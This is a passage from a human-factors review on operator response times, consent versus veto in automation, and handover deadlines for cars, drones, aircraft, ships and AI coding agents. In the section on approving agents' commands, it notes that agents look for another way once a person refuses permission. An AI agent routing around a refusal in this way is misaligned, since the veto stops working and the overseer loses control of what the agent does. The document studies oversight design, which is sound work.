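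The proposal also depends on how far ahead the car can detect a problem. A car that can detect obstacles 250 metres ahead can give about seven seconds' warning at 130 km/h, even if it predicts that the driver will need twelve. It can warn the driver as early as needed about a motorway exit on its map, but not about an obstacle that has just come into view. For unexpected obstacles, Zhang and colleagues recommended longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles. A car could also slow down earlier when its driver is distracted.

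### Using the three levels to place the handover

With some driver-assistance systems, such as adaptive cruise control, the driver has to notice when to take over. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows down to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver steers. Goodrich and Boer (2003), in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, used Rasmussen's levels to decide where such a system's role should end and the driver's should begin.

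In Goodrich and Boer's model, the driver supervises at the knowledge-based level, decides when to switch between skills at the rule-based level, and works the pedals at the skill-based level. They identified three skills for controlling speed: holding a chosen speed, following another car at a comfortable distance, and braking actively to avoid a collision. Experienced drivers already have a rule for when to switch from following to active braking. Goodrich and Boer therefore proposed that cruise control should hold the speed and follow other cars, but leave active braking to the driver. The driver would then take over at the point where they would normally start to brake, so they would not have to learn a new limit.

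To find this boundary, they put people in a simulator with ordinary cruise control set to 20 metres per second. At random intervals, another car cut in front, and the driver had to decide whether to brake. Goodrich and Boer described each situation with two quantities. One was closing speed divided by distance, the same measure of urgency as in the studies of ordinary braking. The other was time headway:

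time headway = distance / own speed

If a driver is travelling at 20 metres per second and a car cuts in 20 metres ahead at 16 metres per second, the headway is 20/20, or one second. The urgency, which is the closing speed divided by the distance, is 4/20, or 0.2 per second. A driver may not brake for a short headway if the other car is pulling away. Goodrich and Boer weighed how unacceptable the headway was against how acceptable the closing rate was, and drew the boundary where the first began to outweigh the second.

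The boundary correctly separated braking from not braking in over 85% of the simulator samples. In a second experiment, with professional drivers on a test track, it produced one false alarm and no misses. These figures somewhat overstate its accuracy, because in each experiment the boundary was chosen to best fit the same data it was tested on. They still support the idea that drivers switch from following to braking at a fairly predictable point.

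The evidence that a matching system makes take-overs easier is less direct. Goodrich and Boer cited a simulator study of a cruise control with limited braking. Most drivers waited for a warning before intervening, and some crashed. Goodrich and Boer thought the drivers waited to see whether the system could handle the situation because its limit no longer matched one they knew. This explanation is plausible, but a proper test would compare that system with one whose limit did match.

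Goodrich and Boer used Rasmussen's levels to help choose which tasks to automate, then used drivers' own braking to decide where to put the limit, so they did not need a standard duration for rule-based behaviour. Their use of the taxonomy is closer to Rasmussen's own work on displays than to the response-time curves that engineers later attached to his levels.

Goodrich and Boer's design works only if the driver is paying attention. They thought having to steer would help keep drivers' eyes on the road. A Level 3 driver who is reading cannot see the gap ahead shrinking, so a familiar braking point does not help until something makes the driver look up. Goodrich and Boer also left the knowledge-based level for future research, so their design does not cover a driver who looks up and finds a situation they have no rule for.

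## How long does a person need to approve or veto a machine's proposal?

A take-over request hands the whole driving task back to the driver. Other machines propose a single action, which a person only has to approve or stop. The person spends most of the response time checking whether the proposal is good.

### What silence means

In 1978, MIT engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described a ten-level scale of how a computer and a person can share a decision. Cummings and Mitchell reproduce it in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts alone. The middle levels matter most for time limits.

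| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |

At level 5, *management by consent*, the machine acts only after a person approves. At level 6, *management by exception*, it acts unless a person stops it in time, so the two levels differ only when the person does not answer.

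| | Person approves | Person rejects | Person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Machine acts | Machine does not act | Machine does not act |
| Exception | Machine acts | Machine does not act | Machine acts when the time limit ends |

The countdown in the invented chemical plant is an example of management by exception, because the system cuts the feed unless the operator cancels. Under management by consent, the feed would stay on until the operator agreed to cut it, and a slow operator might let the vessel overheat.

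A little arithmetic shows what each arrangement costs. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *n* the non-response probability, and *m* the chance that a person who does finish checking still misses the error. The share of proposals that are both wrong and carried out is

consent: e × (1 − n) × m

exception: e × (n + (1 − n) × m)

Suppose 5% of proposals are wrong, people run out of time on 10%, and they miss a fifth of the errors in the proposals they have time to review. Out of 1,000 proposals, the machine carries out 9 wrong ones under consent and 14 under exception, but consent also delays 95 good actions past the deadline. If a shorter limit means people run out of time on 50% of proposals, the number of wrong actions falls to 5 under consent and rises to 30 under exception, while consent delays 475 good ones.

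### Why checking takes longer than reacting

A proposal recommends an action, whereas an alarm signals that something has changed. A wrong proposal usually looks just like a right one, so to tell them apart, a person has to understand the situation, work out what the action would do, and look for a reason against it. Airline pilots can begin a collision-avoidance manoeuvre within seconds largely because they are trained to follow the command without checking it first.

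Approval time depends heavily on what the screen shows. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) had five experienced military operators monitor the health of five simulated drones. At first, the operators could see only one drone's readings at a time and had to compare each reading with a paper checklist. One pass over a single drone took five minutes on average. A new display then showed all five sets of readings together and marked each value as normal, doubtful or faulty. A pass now took two minutes, and operators noticed most faults early, in about five seconds, but the display did not help them find the source of a fault, which had taken an average of 13 minutes and was often impossible. The same five people used every version, so practice may account for some of the gain.

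An operator can veto a machine's proposal more easily when five seconds is enough to notice a problem. If the operator has to understand the cause before judging the proposal, a 30-second limit may be far too short.

Operators who supervise several machines also have to switch between them. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013), a US Air Force report, describes a display for people who move from one drone's camera to another's. The display pulled back to a view from high above and then flew down to the second drone, which took 7.5 seconds in the automatic version. People made better decisions about where to point the new camera after this transition than after an instant switch, because the extra seconds gave them a chance to see where they were.

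*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* models two reasons a drone may wait for attention: the operator is busy with another drone, or has not realised that this one needs attention. The second kind of wait cut the estimated number of drones one person could handle by 36%, even under management by exception, which is supposed to keep the operator's workload low.

### One proposal, three kinds of checking

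Coding agents, AI programs that write and run software for a person, often ask for permission before running a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. Such scripts commonly install software, and the request looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

A developer who has approved this prompt a hundred times may press the key almost without reading, which is close to skill-based behaviour. Another may apply a rule, such as approving set-up scripts from the company's own projects and rejecting the rest. A third may open the script and work out what it would do to the files on this computer, which is knowledge-based behaviour. The three checks might take a second, several seconds and half an hour. If all three developers approve, the record shows the same key press for each.

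A proposal's wording is therefore a poor guide to how long a proper check takes, which also depends on who is reading and what could be wrong. In Rasmussen's terms, the developer can read the script's name as a sign or its contents as symbols, but the prompt shows only the name.

### Experiments with several unmanned aircraft

Much of the research on consent and veto comes from the armed forces, which wanted one person to control several drones. In 2002 Ruff and colleagues compared manual control, consent and exception in a simulation of up to four remotely operated vehicles. Porat and colleagues report that people performed clearly better with consent than with either alternative. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) report in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* that consent also produced the best ratings of situation awareness (knowing what is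 going on and what will happen next) and the most trust.

It is less clear whether the result held up. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues count a 2004 follow-up as further support for consent, while Cummings and Mitchell write that it found no difference. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise drones, co-wrote both accounts.

A machine's help can also slow people down. Ruff and Calhoun describe an experiment on planning routes for one or three drones, apparently the one that Calhoun, Draper and Ruff published in 2009. With high automation, people took longer to finish the routing task because they spent time checking suggestions from an aid they knew was imperfect. Planning a simple route may be quicker than working out why a computer chose a different one.

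Cummings and Mitchell tested a veto with a time limit. Twelve people each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The experimenters split them among four levels of computer support, so only three had the veto. For these three, the computer armed and fired every weapon, but a coloured box appeared up to 30 seconds before each action so that they could stop it. Messages in a chat window removed some targets from the plan. Anyone who overlooked a message, or failed to connect it with the right box, could let the computer destroy a target that was no longer in the plan.

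Across all four groups, people destroyed one wrong target in sessions with few changes of plan and seven in sessions with many. Each person had roughly two chances to make this mistake in the session with few changes and three in the session with many, so the error rate rose from about 4% to about 19%.

The veto group destroyed more wrong targets than two of the other three groups, all of which fired by hand. Cummings and Mitchell saw this as evidence of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's solution without looking for evidence against it. That conclusion is shaky because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The third manual group, which had the least computer support, also made more of these errors than those two, although it had no computer decision to trust.

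The experiment also does not show whether 30 seconds was enough, because Cummings and Mitchell did not report how long people took to veto. They describe one overloaded participant who took nearly five minutes to notice that an aircraft had stopped following its plan and was circling over a target.

They also found that scores in the busy sessions were worst when the computer only made suggestions, the level they treated as closest to consent. But these suggestions were about the timetable. The computer predicted busy periods and recommended moving an attack, and people responded by asking for so many delays that they added to their own work. A designer can therefore learn something from this result about bad advice, but very little about asking permission before firing.

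### When the machine is usually right

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system would fire unless the operator vetoed the engagement within about 15 seconds. It shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues attribute the operators' failure to veto to automation bias under the stress of combat, and add that the displays were confusing and often wrong and the operators lacked training. A longer limit might not have saved the aircraft, because the displays gave operators no reliable information to check the computer against.

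People who must approve each proposal can still accept wrong ones. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a 2006 project by Dunlap and colleagues in which a person had to accept or reject each plan from a group of simulated combat drones. The operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and the drones destroyed more non-targets at higher levels of automation. Ruff and Calhoun report that people in their routing experiments similarly missed an error that came after a run of reliable suggestions.

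Keeping the last step for the person may still help hold their attention. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) had 12 pilots fly a simulator while watching lights and gauges and dealing with targets on the ground. The computer found each target in both conditions, but in one it also fired, and in the other the pilot released the weapon. Pilots responded faster to the lights and gauges when they had to release the weapon themselves, although Hancock had expected them to do better on their other tasks when the computer handled the targets completely. Neither condition included a timed veto, so the study doesn't show how one would compare.

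Mixing arrangements creates another difficulty. In several of Ruff and Calhoun's experiments, people assigned tasks to drones and then approved new routes for them. They generally did worse when one step was highly automated and the other was not than when both had a similar level of automation, probably because they lost track of which setting applied. Such a mistake could be serious if one screen treats silence as a refusal and the next treats it as approval.

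When Ruff and Calhoun's participants could choose between consent and veto in an image-analysis task, highly extraverted people tended to pick veto and less extraverted people tended to pick consent. If designers let operators choose, the setting may therefore reflect the operators' personality more than the risk.

### Several proposals at once

A time limit that is long enough for one proposal can be too short for two. Suppose two drones propose to fire at the same moment, each giving the operator 30 seconds to veto, and the operator needs 20 seconds to check each proposal in turn. The second check would end after 40 seconds, ten seconds after the second drone had fired. In tests with one proposal at a time, the same operator would always have finished with ten seconds to spare.

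Proposals can also come so often that the person has no time for anything else. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* reports an experiment in which a computer kept replanning the work of several drones and prompting the operator to consider the new plan. Rapid replanning raised the operators' workload and made the system perform worse. Poor performance was associated with disagreement about when to accept a new plan.

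### Does less time make people rely on the machine?

Under management by exception, a shorter time limit automatically increases reliance on the machine, since every unfinished check becomes an approval. An error count alone cannot show whether people also judge proposals differently when they are short of time, because somebody in a hurry may make more mistakes without trusting the machine any more than before.

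A better measure compares cases where the machine is right with cases where it is wrong:

reliance = share correct when the machine is right − share correct when it is wrong

Scores for following the machine range from zero, for a person who ignores it, to 100 percentage points, for one who always follows it. In *Investigation of Error Rates When Controlling Multiple Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles* (Prabhala and Gallimore, 2004), 12 volunteers looked at pictures from three simulated drones and decided whether each target was friendly or hostile. In one version, a computer labelled every target but was wrong half the time.

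| Computer's label | Person correct | No identification | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 86.1% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| Wrong | 85.2% | 2.8% | 12.0% |
| No label | 89.7% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

The difference between the first two rows is less than one percentage point, so people hardly relied on the labels. That was sensible, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information about whether a target is a friend or an enemy. Each mission had 18 targets in 350 seconds, or one about every 19 seconds, which suggests that a fairly brisk pace does not force people to follow a machine when they can see the answer in the picture. Prabhala and Gallimore thought operators might have trusted the computer too much when it was always on. Their figures fit distraction better than trust, because even when the label was right, people made errors more often than when they had no label.

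To find out what a shorter limit does, a designer would need this comparison at two different limits. The invented results below show why.

| Time limit | Correct when machine is right | Correct when machine is wrong | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| 10 s, people follow the machine | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| 10 s, people guess more | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

People in the second row have saved time by agreeing with the machine, and better evidence for or against its proposal would help them. People in the third row have become worse at the task but rely on the machine no more than before. They mostly need more time or less work.

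Having less time probably increases people's reliance on a machine most when the machine is usually right, a proper check is slow, and stopping the machine has drawbacks. Agreeing then saves a lot of time and seldom leads to trouble. The effect should be smaller where an error is visible at a glance or where people already distrust the machine. In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), users of AI agents said they sometimes skipped their review because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

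### Approving what AI agents do

Approving an agent's commands is now an everyday form of management by consent. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, was designed to ask before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, quotes an Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of prompts. By August 2026 the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

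A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If three commands in every hundred deserve rejection, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

A more informative test, run by Anthropic, used commands known to be dangerous. The blog Hyrax reports that people stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall during the session. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it used these findings to support making automatic screening the default on most of its plans. Still, fatigue or habit seems the likeliest explanation for the drop within a session, unless the later commands were harder to recognise as dangerous.

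Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of single prompts. Hyrax concludes that people read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. That may be so, but people can also have more reasons to reject a plan. For example, a developer may reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem.

Habit also seems to build up over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compared early and later reviews by each of 400 people who had reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. In their later reviews, people approved more often and scrutinised less. Some of the extra approvals may have been justified, since the agents could have improved during the study or reviewers could have learned which changes were safe.

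*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. In effect, they have moved from consent to a form of exception, though without a countdown before each action. They have to notice a bad action while the agent is working, and they may have only as long as the command takes to run.

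*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not given enough information to judge the command (some involved both). People who approve everything in advance accept the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. At 20 seconds each, 200 prompts would take more than an hour to check.

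Designers can reduce this load by having the agent ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that prompts fell by 84% when the agent could act without approval inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off area where its commands can do little harm. In the example above, that would leave 32 prompts, or about 11 minutes of checking. This works only if the sandbox is set up correctly.

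Prompts could also show more than they do in most products, which display only the raw command on a single line and don't explain what it would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that the prompt show whether the person could undo the action. It also points out that any veto is limited because agents are built to look for another way when a person refuses permission. The person may then have to recognise the same bad idea in a different command.

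All these figures are counts of approvals, errors or prompts, and none measures how many seconds people spent on each decision. A designer therefore cannot tell from them whether people failed because they looked too briefly or because they did not understand what they saw. A forced pause before the approve button might help with the first problem but not the second.

### Dividing the work by level

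If people cannot check everything, somebody has to choose what they check. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, makes this choice using Rasmussen's levels and adds a fourth, expertise, which people gain by using their knowledge in many different and uncertain situations. In her account, a pilot who has dealt with many failures is more expert than one who has flown the same number of hours without any.

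Cummings adds uncertainty as a second consideration. Skill-based work such as holding an aircraft on course suits a machine if its sensors are reliable and uncertainty is low. Rule-based work can suit a machine too, but the machine may pick the wrong rule or miss something its designers didn't anticipate. For example, a route planner can find the shortest path and still send a driver onto a road blocked by an accident. Cummings sees rule-based work as the best opportunity for people and machines to work together. As uncertainty grows, she gives more of the work to people, especially where it calls for knowledge and expertise.

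For approvals, this suggests letting routine actions through and saving the person's time for uncertain ones. But uncertain proposals also take the longest to check, so a designer who follows this advice should expect fewer prompts but longer response times, and cannot keep a time limit based on routine approvals.

Expertise, the fourth level, fits awkwardly with the other three because Rasmussen's levels describe how a person arrives at an action, while expertise describes the person. Klein's fire commanders were experts, yet most of their decisions were rule-based. The division of labour is also out of date, because coding agents now do work that Cummings would have put in the upper levels, and people check it.

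Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object to predicting human performance from a level of automation. They found that only four of the 18 experiments combined in an influential 2014 review had used participants other than students. With more automation, routine performance got worse in one of those four, improved in another, and did not change in the remaining two, one of which was Cummings and Mitchell's. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment with licensed nuclear operators, more automation improved situation awareness but did not affect performance or workload.

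They also argue that real systems cannot be ranked neatly. Several airlines began with policies that ranked cockpit automation by level, then dropped them because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in ways that no single ranking covers. The Sheridan-Verplank scale has a similar problem because its levels describe different things. Levels 2 to 4 concern how many options the computer offers, levels 5 and 6 concern who has the final say, and levels 7 to 9 concern what the computer tells the person afterwards. A system could offer several options and also act on one of them if nobody objects.

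Cummings makes the point that the scale gives engineers a common language. This is useful for setting a time limit, because a designer who specifies level 6 has settled that silence counts as approval. But the level does not predict how many bad proposals people will catch in 30 seconds, just as the label "rule-based" did not predict how many crews would respond in time.

Jamieson and Skraaning add that, when designing control rooms, they found no answers in research on levels of automation to questions such as whether one operator or the whole crew should deal with the machine. With a timed veto, that choice could determine whether anyone responds, because if four people can stop an action, each may let the countdown run out, assuming that another has checked it.

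## What should happen when the person cannot answer in time?

In the invented chemical plant, 99% of operators would cancel an unnecessary shutdown within 102 seconds of the alarm, but no countdown longer than 70 seconds is safe. The designer can change the time available, the time the operator needs, and what the system does when nobody answers.

The system could give the operator more time by halving the feed of chemicals as soon as the alarm sounds. Suppose heat builds up in proportion to the feed, and halving the feed takes 30 seconds to have an effect, just as cutting it does. After those 30 seconds, the vessel would have 70 of its 100 seconds left, and at half the feed they would last 140. The latest safe moment to cut the feed would move from 70 to 140 seconds after the alarm, and only about 0.3% of operators would respond later than that. Production would fall briefly after every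 alarm.

If the designer keeps the 70-second limit, the median response time would have to fall from 20 seconds to about 14 for 99% of operators to answer in time, assuming the spread of response times stays the same. Better training or a display that puts both flow meters next to the vessel's temperature might achieve this, but the designer would have to time operators again to find out.

A few operators will still be late, so the designer also has to decide what the system should do when no one responds. The American nuclear standard required automation or a redesign when an action failed its time tests, but automatic actions can be wrong too.

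### An engine failure during take-off

In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003), an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, analysed a decision that pilots have almost no time to make, which is whether to reject a take-off when an engine fails. Every take-off has a decision speed, V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should reject the take-off. If it fails later, too little runway may be left to stop, so the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing.

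The pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether it justifies stopping, and pull back the throttles. If an airliner gains four knots a second, an engine failure eight knots below V1 leaves the pilot two seconds. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms similar to those of an engine failure.

Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alert when the pilot has the final say and when the computer does. The pilot should have the final say well below V1, but the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between those speeds, the answer depends on the circumstances.

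A much simpler version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the computer would reject the take-off after every alert, while the pilot would judge each one. An unnecessary rejection costs 10 units, and failing to reject in time after a real failure costs 100. The expected losses are

computer: (1 − q) × 10

pilot: q × h × 100 + (1 − q) × f × 10

Here *q* is the share of alerts that are genuine, *h* is the chance that the pilot is too late after a genuine failure, and *f* is the chance that the pilot rejects the take-off after a false alert. The table uses an assumed value of 0.2 for *f*.

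| Situation | q | h | Expected loss, computer | Expected loss, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well below V1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Just below V1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 24.4 |
| Just below V1, mostly false alerts | 0.1 | 0.3 | 9.0 | 4.8 |

Well below V1, the pilot does slightly better than the computer by ignoring most of the false alerts. Just below V1, the pilot is late so often that automatic rejection is about twelve times better. But if nine alerts in ten are false, the computer's unnecessary rejections do more harm than the pilot's late ones.

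The result can also reverse if acting unnecessarily does more harm. Suppose running off the end of the runway counts as 100 units of harm. If half the alerts are genuine and the pilot is late 30% of the time, the pilot becomes the better choice once an unnecessary rejection counts as more than 37.5 units. On a long, dry runway, it would probably count as less than that. Firing a missile at a friendly aircraft could easily do more harm than firing too late at an enemy.

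*h* is the hardest number to find because it depends on the slow tail of response times, but part of Inagaki's conclusion holds without an exact value. As the time left shrinks towards zero, every pilot will be too late. The computer must therefore do better than the pilot when the plane is close enough to V1, provided its alerts are reliable and its mistakes are not too serious.

Inagaki also looked for ways to make the pilot faster. The usual message, "Engine failure", means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot also has to take the speed into account. Inagaki suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. In an experiment reported in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999), this worked better than the conventional message, but decisions were less accurate than when authority could pass between the pilot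 and the computer.

The question is still open for aircraft that take off automatically. Fercho and Newton (2026), in *Human Factors and Safety Considerations for Automatic Takeoff Capabilities and Operations*, reviewed 14 studies for the FAA, covering light aircraft and aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. They found that "continue" or "reject" messages helped pilots decide faster, provided the display also showed the reason. Their summary gives no times in seconds, so it does not help a designer estimate how many pilots would meet a two-second deadline.

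Fercho and Newton also report that current prototypes leave it to the pilot to reject a take-off at high speed, by pulling back the throttles or pressing a disconnect button. These systems automate much of the routine take-off, including keeping to the centreline and lifting the nose, so the pilot has mainly been watching when the most urgent decision arises. Inagaki's analysis suggests that, if the alerts are reliable, the automation should make that decision very close to V1.

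### Acting, holding or moving to a safe state

When time runs out, a system can carry out its proposal, hold off, or move to a safe state such as a shutdown, but none of these is safe in every situation. The system acts by default under management by exception and holds off by default under management by consent.

Suppose an office program proposes to rename 400 files and asks for approval while the user is at lunch. Waiting for the user delays the work by an hour at most. Now suppose two survey drones are 600 metres apart and flying towards each other, each at 15 metres per second. If the software waits for somebody to approve a turn and nobody does, the drones will collide in 20 seconds.

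| Situation | Act | Hold | Move to a safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming files | Saves an hour, but the user may have to undo it | Harmless delay | Same as holding |
| Drones on a collision course | Avoids the collision if the position data are right | Collision in 20 seconds | Works if the drones can hover |
| Engine alert just before V1 | Stops in time, perhaps unnecessarily | Pilot may stop too late | Same as acting |
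| Engine alert just after V1 | Continues the take-off | Pilot may wrongly try to stop | No safe state on the runway |

A vehicle cannot always stay where it is while it waits for a person's decision. A drone with rotors can hover, but one with fixed wings has to keep moving. During take-off, stopping is the safe choice until V1 and a dangerous one immediately afterwards, so an automatic system that stopped the take-off a second too late could cause an accident.

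In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that whether a person or a machine should respond to a failure depends on how fast it develops and whether the process can be stopped. If shutting down is simple and inexpensive, it should happen automatically. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so a person or a machine has to stabilise it. If several minutes are available, an operator can work out what is happening and act. If the failure takes only seconds and comes without warning, the response has to be automatic and reliable. Bainbridge argued that if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

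A system can also wait for the person until the last safe moment and then act. Inagaki describes a device for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot pulls up hard, the computer does not intervene. If the pilot does nothing, perhaps after losing consciousness, the computer flies the manoeuvre itself. Acting is a good default here because there is seldom a good reason to fly into the ground. (An automated car that slows to a stop when its driver does not take over works in a similar way.)

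A general argument for letting the machine step in without being asked comes from the engineer William Rouse, quoted by Inagaki. People who need help most have the least time to ask for it, and if they had time to instruct and monitor a machine, they could probably do the task without it. The main argument against is that machines also fail, so people may have to constantly watch a computer that can take control, which adds to the work it was supposed to reduce.

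Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated the emergency steps for closing off a pipe after a tube bursts in a nuclear plant's steam generator. They compared automation that asked for permission, automation that acted unless the operator vetoed it, and automation that acted and then informed the operator. On average, the steps took the least time with the veto, but workload was lowest when the automation acted first and informed the operator afterwards. Both results depend on the times and failure rates that the researchers gave their simulated operators and machines.

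### Response deadlines for autonomous ships

A designer who wants to let operators leave the controls has to know when to call them back. For ships, Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, propose comparing two times. The *response deadline*, T_DL, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe without help in a given situation. The *maximum response time*, T_MR, is the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The operator can safely be away only if

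T_DL > T_MR

Rødseth and colleagues suggest rough values for T_MR of one minute for crew who are awake but doing something else, and 20 minutes for crew who are asleep. The bridge could then be empty on a calm night at sea but would need a full crew in port.

Suppose a ship's sensors detect a vessel six nautical miles ahead, and the two ships are approaching each other at a combined speed of 30 knots. They will meet in 12 minutes. If the automation cannot handle the encounter and a turn has to begin at least four minutes before the ships meet, the operator has eight minutes to respond. That is enough time for an operator who is eating lunch, but not for one who is asleep.

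Most merchant ships are slow and have room to manoeuvre, so deadlines of several minutes are realistic. Ships are also expensive enough to justify a control centre on land with people ready to intervene. In an automated car, the deadline for responding to an unexpected obstacle may be a few seconds.

The rule works only if the system can calculate its own deadline. Rødseth and colleagues call this *constrained* automation. With *partial* automation, the system can keep control for a while but cannot calculate for how long, so operators must judge whether it is safe to leave. The aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett considers this a common design failure. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, she said that most autonomous systems cannot detect their own limits and request help, so a supervisor has to sit and wait for something to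 go wrong.

The maximum response time, T_MR, is the less certain side of the comparison. Because response times have no natural maximum, any figure for it is either a high percentile or a guess. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* relies on expert knowledge to estimate it for ocean-going merchant ships. That is a reasonable start, but people often estimate their own response times badly, as EPRI found with nuclear operators. Ship designers could instead hold unannounced drills at night and measure how long the crew take both to reach the bridge and to understand the situation.

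Rødseth and colleagues want to write such times into a ship's *operational envelope*, which describes the conditions the ship can handle and who is responsible for what in each. They compared six sets of guidelines for approving autonomous ships and found that only the code from Lloyd's Register, a company that certifies ships, did not discuss how people and automation divide responsibility. Later research for the same company, *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, recommends an operational envelope that includes this division.

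Even with a well-chosen deadline, the ship needs a default action in case the crew do not come in time. Stopping in a busy channel may be no safer than carrying on.

### Displays that make diagnosis easier

If neither a longer deadline nor an automatic action is acceptable, the designer can try to reduce the time the operator needs to think, for example by using ecological interface design. Rasmussen and Vicente (1988), in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, wanted displays designed this way to support all three levels of behaviour without forcing people to a higher level than necessary.

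Vicente and Rasmussen were particularly concerned with faults that nobody has anticipated. A designer who chooses what to display by listing possible faults will leave out the information operators need to handle the unanticipated ones.

The method therefore starts from the relationships that hold between measurements when the plant is working normally. For example, the water flowing into a sealed pipe equals the water flowing out. A fault breaks at least one of these relationships, even if nobody has seen that fault before. The display shows the relationships as shapes or lines, so the operator can see a mismatch without calculating it.

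To find the relationships, the designer describes the plant at several levels. In process control, Vicente and Rasmussen use five: the plant's purpose, its flows of mass and energy, its general functions (such as cooling), its equipment, and the equipment's appearance and location. An operator can look at the higher levels to see why a pump matters and at the lower levels to see how the plant provides cooling.

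In the invented chemical plant, such a display might show the heat the reaction produces next to the heat the water carries away. When both flow meters read low and the vessel gets colder, a conventional screen gives the operator three numbers to interpret. The ecological display would show that the reaction appears to be producing much less heat, which suggests that it has stalled. However, the display would calculate that heat from the same sensors, so a faulty temperature sensor would distort it too. The operator would still have to work out whether the reaction or a sensor had failed, but in fewer steps.

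The best test with nuclear operators found that ecological displays helped in only one kind of situation. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) had six licensed crews use traditional, improved traditional and ecological displays in a full-scale reactor simulator. The crews could resolve three of the six scenarios by following procedures but had to reason through the other three. An expert scored the performance of each crew's turbine operator before and after the first alarm.

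Overall, the type of display made no significant difference to performance scores (p = 0.41). The ecological displays helped noticeably when operators were monitoring for an unanticipated fault before the first alarm. They did not help operators deal with the same faults after the alarm, although the theory had predicted this. The experiment had only six crews, so it could have missed a moderate benefit in other conditions. Lau and colleagues measured performance scores, not response times, so the result does not show how many seconds an operator would save. It suggests that the displays can lengthen the time available, because an operator who spots a fault before the alarm has longer to deal with it.

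In the same trials, Burns, Jamieson and colleagues similarly found that ecological displays improved situation awareness in scenarios the plant's designers had not planned for, but not where procedures were available. They recommended adding displays designed around particular tasks for work that follows procedures.

Better evidence on speed comes from the petrochemical industry. Jamieson (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, tested professional operators on an industrial simulator. Those with an ecological display finished the trials faster and used fewer control actions than those with the plant's existing displays, but their diagnoses improved only when the display also included information about their tasks.

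Experiments with medical displays show the same gap between speed and accuracy. *A Review of Visual Representations of Physiologic Data* describes an experiment from 2000 in which people recognised a patient's problem faster from shapes than from numbers, but no more accurately. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes another in which everyone with a conventional monitor identified a simulated loss of blood, but three people with an ecological display did not. The designers then studied where people had looked and rearranged the display.

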